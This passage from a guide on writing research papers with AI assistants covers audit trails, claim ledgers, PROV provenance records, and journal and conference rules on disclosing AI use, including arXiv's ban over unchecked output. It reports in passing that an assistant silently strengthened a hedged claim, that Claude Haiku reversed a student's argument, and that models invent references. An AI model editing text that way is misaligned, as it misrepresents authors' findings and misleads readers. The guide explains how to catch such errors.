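An author can avoid much of this work by asking the assistant for comments instead of edits, such as which sentences are unclear, and then rewriting those sentences without it. Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Those who used it mainly for information or advice wrote essays similar in content to those written without a chatbot, while heavy users' essays formed a separate cluster. The participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the two groups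 may have differed in other ways.

### The audit trail

An audit trail is the dated record that lets someone else repeat the checking. For a paper drafted with an assistant, it should include:

- the notes, and the exact versions of the data, code and lab records behind the paper
- every prompt, with any pasted material, and the assistant's full reply
- the name and version of the model, the date, and whether it could search the web or open files
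- the draft before and after each edit
- the ledger, including old wording and old verdicts
- each correction, with the reason and the name of the person who made it

The author has to save each reply when it is generated, because the same prompt can produce different text on another day and companies withdraw old models. Prompts may contain unpublished data or confidential reviews, so the full record may need to stay with the research data while the ledger goes into the supplement.

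To link the ledger to the drafts, the author gives each claim a permanent number and adds a row whenever its wording changes, instead of typing over the old one. The claim about memory might have this history:

| Claim | Draft | Wording | Verdict | Who and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 6 | "may reflect better spatial memory" | Author's own inference | First author, 12 November |
| 14 | 7 | "suggests better spatial memory" | Not yet checked | Assistant's edit, 3 December |
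| 14 | 8 | "may reflect better spatial memory" | Author's own inference | First author, 4 December |

Before submission, a short script can search the final draft for the latest wording of each claim in the ledger. If it can't find one, someone changed the sentence without updating the ledger. The script won't find claims that are missing from the ledger, so the author also needs to compare the final draft with the last fully checked version.

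A laboratory that wants software to read its audit trails can use PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. PROV describes a history in terms of entities (such as drafts and data files), activities (such as edits and checks) and agents (the people, organisations or software responsible), with standard terms for the links between them. A PROV record of draft 7 could show that it derives from draft 6, that the edit of 3 December produced it, and that the assistant made the edit on the first author's behalf.

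If the laboratory later finds an error in data/latency.csv, a program can follow these links to every draft that used the file. PROV records only where something came from, so someone still has to check whether it is true. For a single paper, a spreadsheet and a folder of numbered drafts can hold the same information.

### What journals, conferences and arXiv require

The rules all make authors responsible for everything in a paper, whatever tool they used, but differ on how much AI use authors have to disclose.

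Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI in January. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should require authors to disclose at submission whether they used AI to produce the work. Authors who did should explain how in the cover letter and, where applicable, in the paper. They should also review the output carefully, and may not list a chatbot as an author or cite AI-generated material as a primary source. Failure to disclose AI use may require corrective action and can count as misconduct. Under ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, a disclosure should name the tool and its purpose.

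The rules also treat a simple grammar edit differently:

| Body | What authors must disclose | Does a grammar edit count? |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Any use of AI in producing the work | Yes, as worded |
| arXiv | Significant use, by the standards of the field | Only if it is significant |
| ICLR 2026 | Any use of a language model | Yes |
| NeurIPS 2026, main programme | Important or unusual use in the research method | No |
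| NeurIPS 2026, position papers | How the authors used AI to prepare the paper | Yes |

ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, can reject a paper without review if its authors break the rules. NeurIPS, another leading conference in the field, exempts routine grammar editing but holds authors responsible for verifying citations. For position papers, which argue for a point of view, authors must commit to using AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes to the text, and NeurIPS may reject the work of those who break that commitment. The grammar exemption depends on what the author asked for, so it would also cover an edit like Claude Haiku's, which reversed the student's argument.

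Conferences have begun to enforce these responsibilities after acceptance. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 papers it had accepted for its 2026 conference. Software flagged the references, human experts confirmed that the works didn't exist, and ACL rejected the papers. It applied the same rule whether a person or a model had written the reference.

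In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. Its examples, quoted by 404 Media, were invented references and leftover remarks from the model, such as a note to replace a table's illustrative data with real numbers. According to CERN Courier (2026), authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, but some will then have to submit work that has already passed peer review, typically for their next three submissions. arXiv usually holds all co-authors jointly responsible, but when a member of a very large collaboration posts a paper without clearance, it leaves the main penalty to the collaboration.

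Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it across so many papers. The ban also covers only errors that leave visible proof, such as a leftover chatbot remark, which can get an author suspended. It doesn't catch an unsourced claim that a study was "blinded", because readers can't distinguish it from a true one by looking at the text.

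### What a disclosure statement tells a reader

Suppose the mouse paper ends with this statement:

> We used an AI assistant to improve the readability of the text. We reviewed the output and take full responsibility for the content.

Readers learn from a disclosure statement that an assistant helped write the text and that the authors take responsibility for any errors. The word "reviewed" in such a statement could mean that two people traced every claim to its source or that one person skimmed the draft. Readers also can't tell whether the assistant edited the text again after the review. The retracted *PNAS* commentary could have included a full disclosure of Copilot use and still contained the same unchecked references.

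A paper without a statement isn't necessarily free of AI-written text either, since some rules don't require one and some authors don't comply. A more useful statement describes the checking as well as the tool:

> We used [assistant and version] in November and December 2026 to draft the methods and discussion from our notes and to shorten the text. Two authors checked every claim in the submitted version against the data, code, lab book or cited paper. The supplement contains the claim ledger.

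This is still the authors' own account, but a reader can check a few rows of the ledger against their sources. Zindulka and colleagues found that people often misremember what a chatbot contributed, so the authors should write the statement from the audit trail, which lists the models, dates and tasks.
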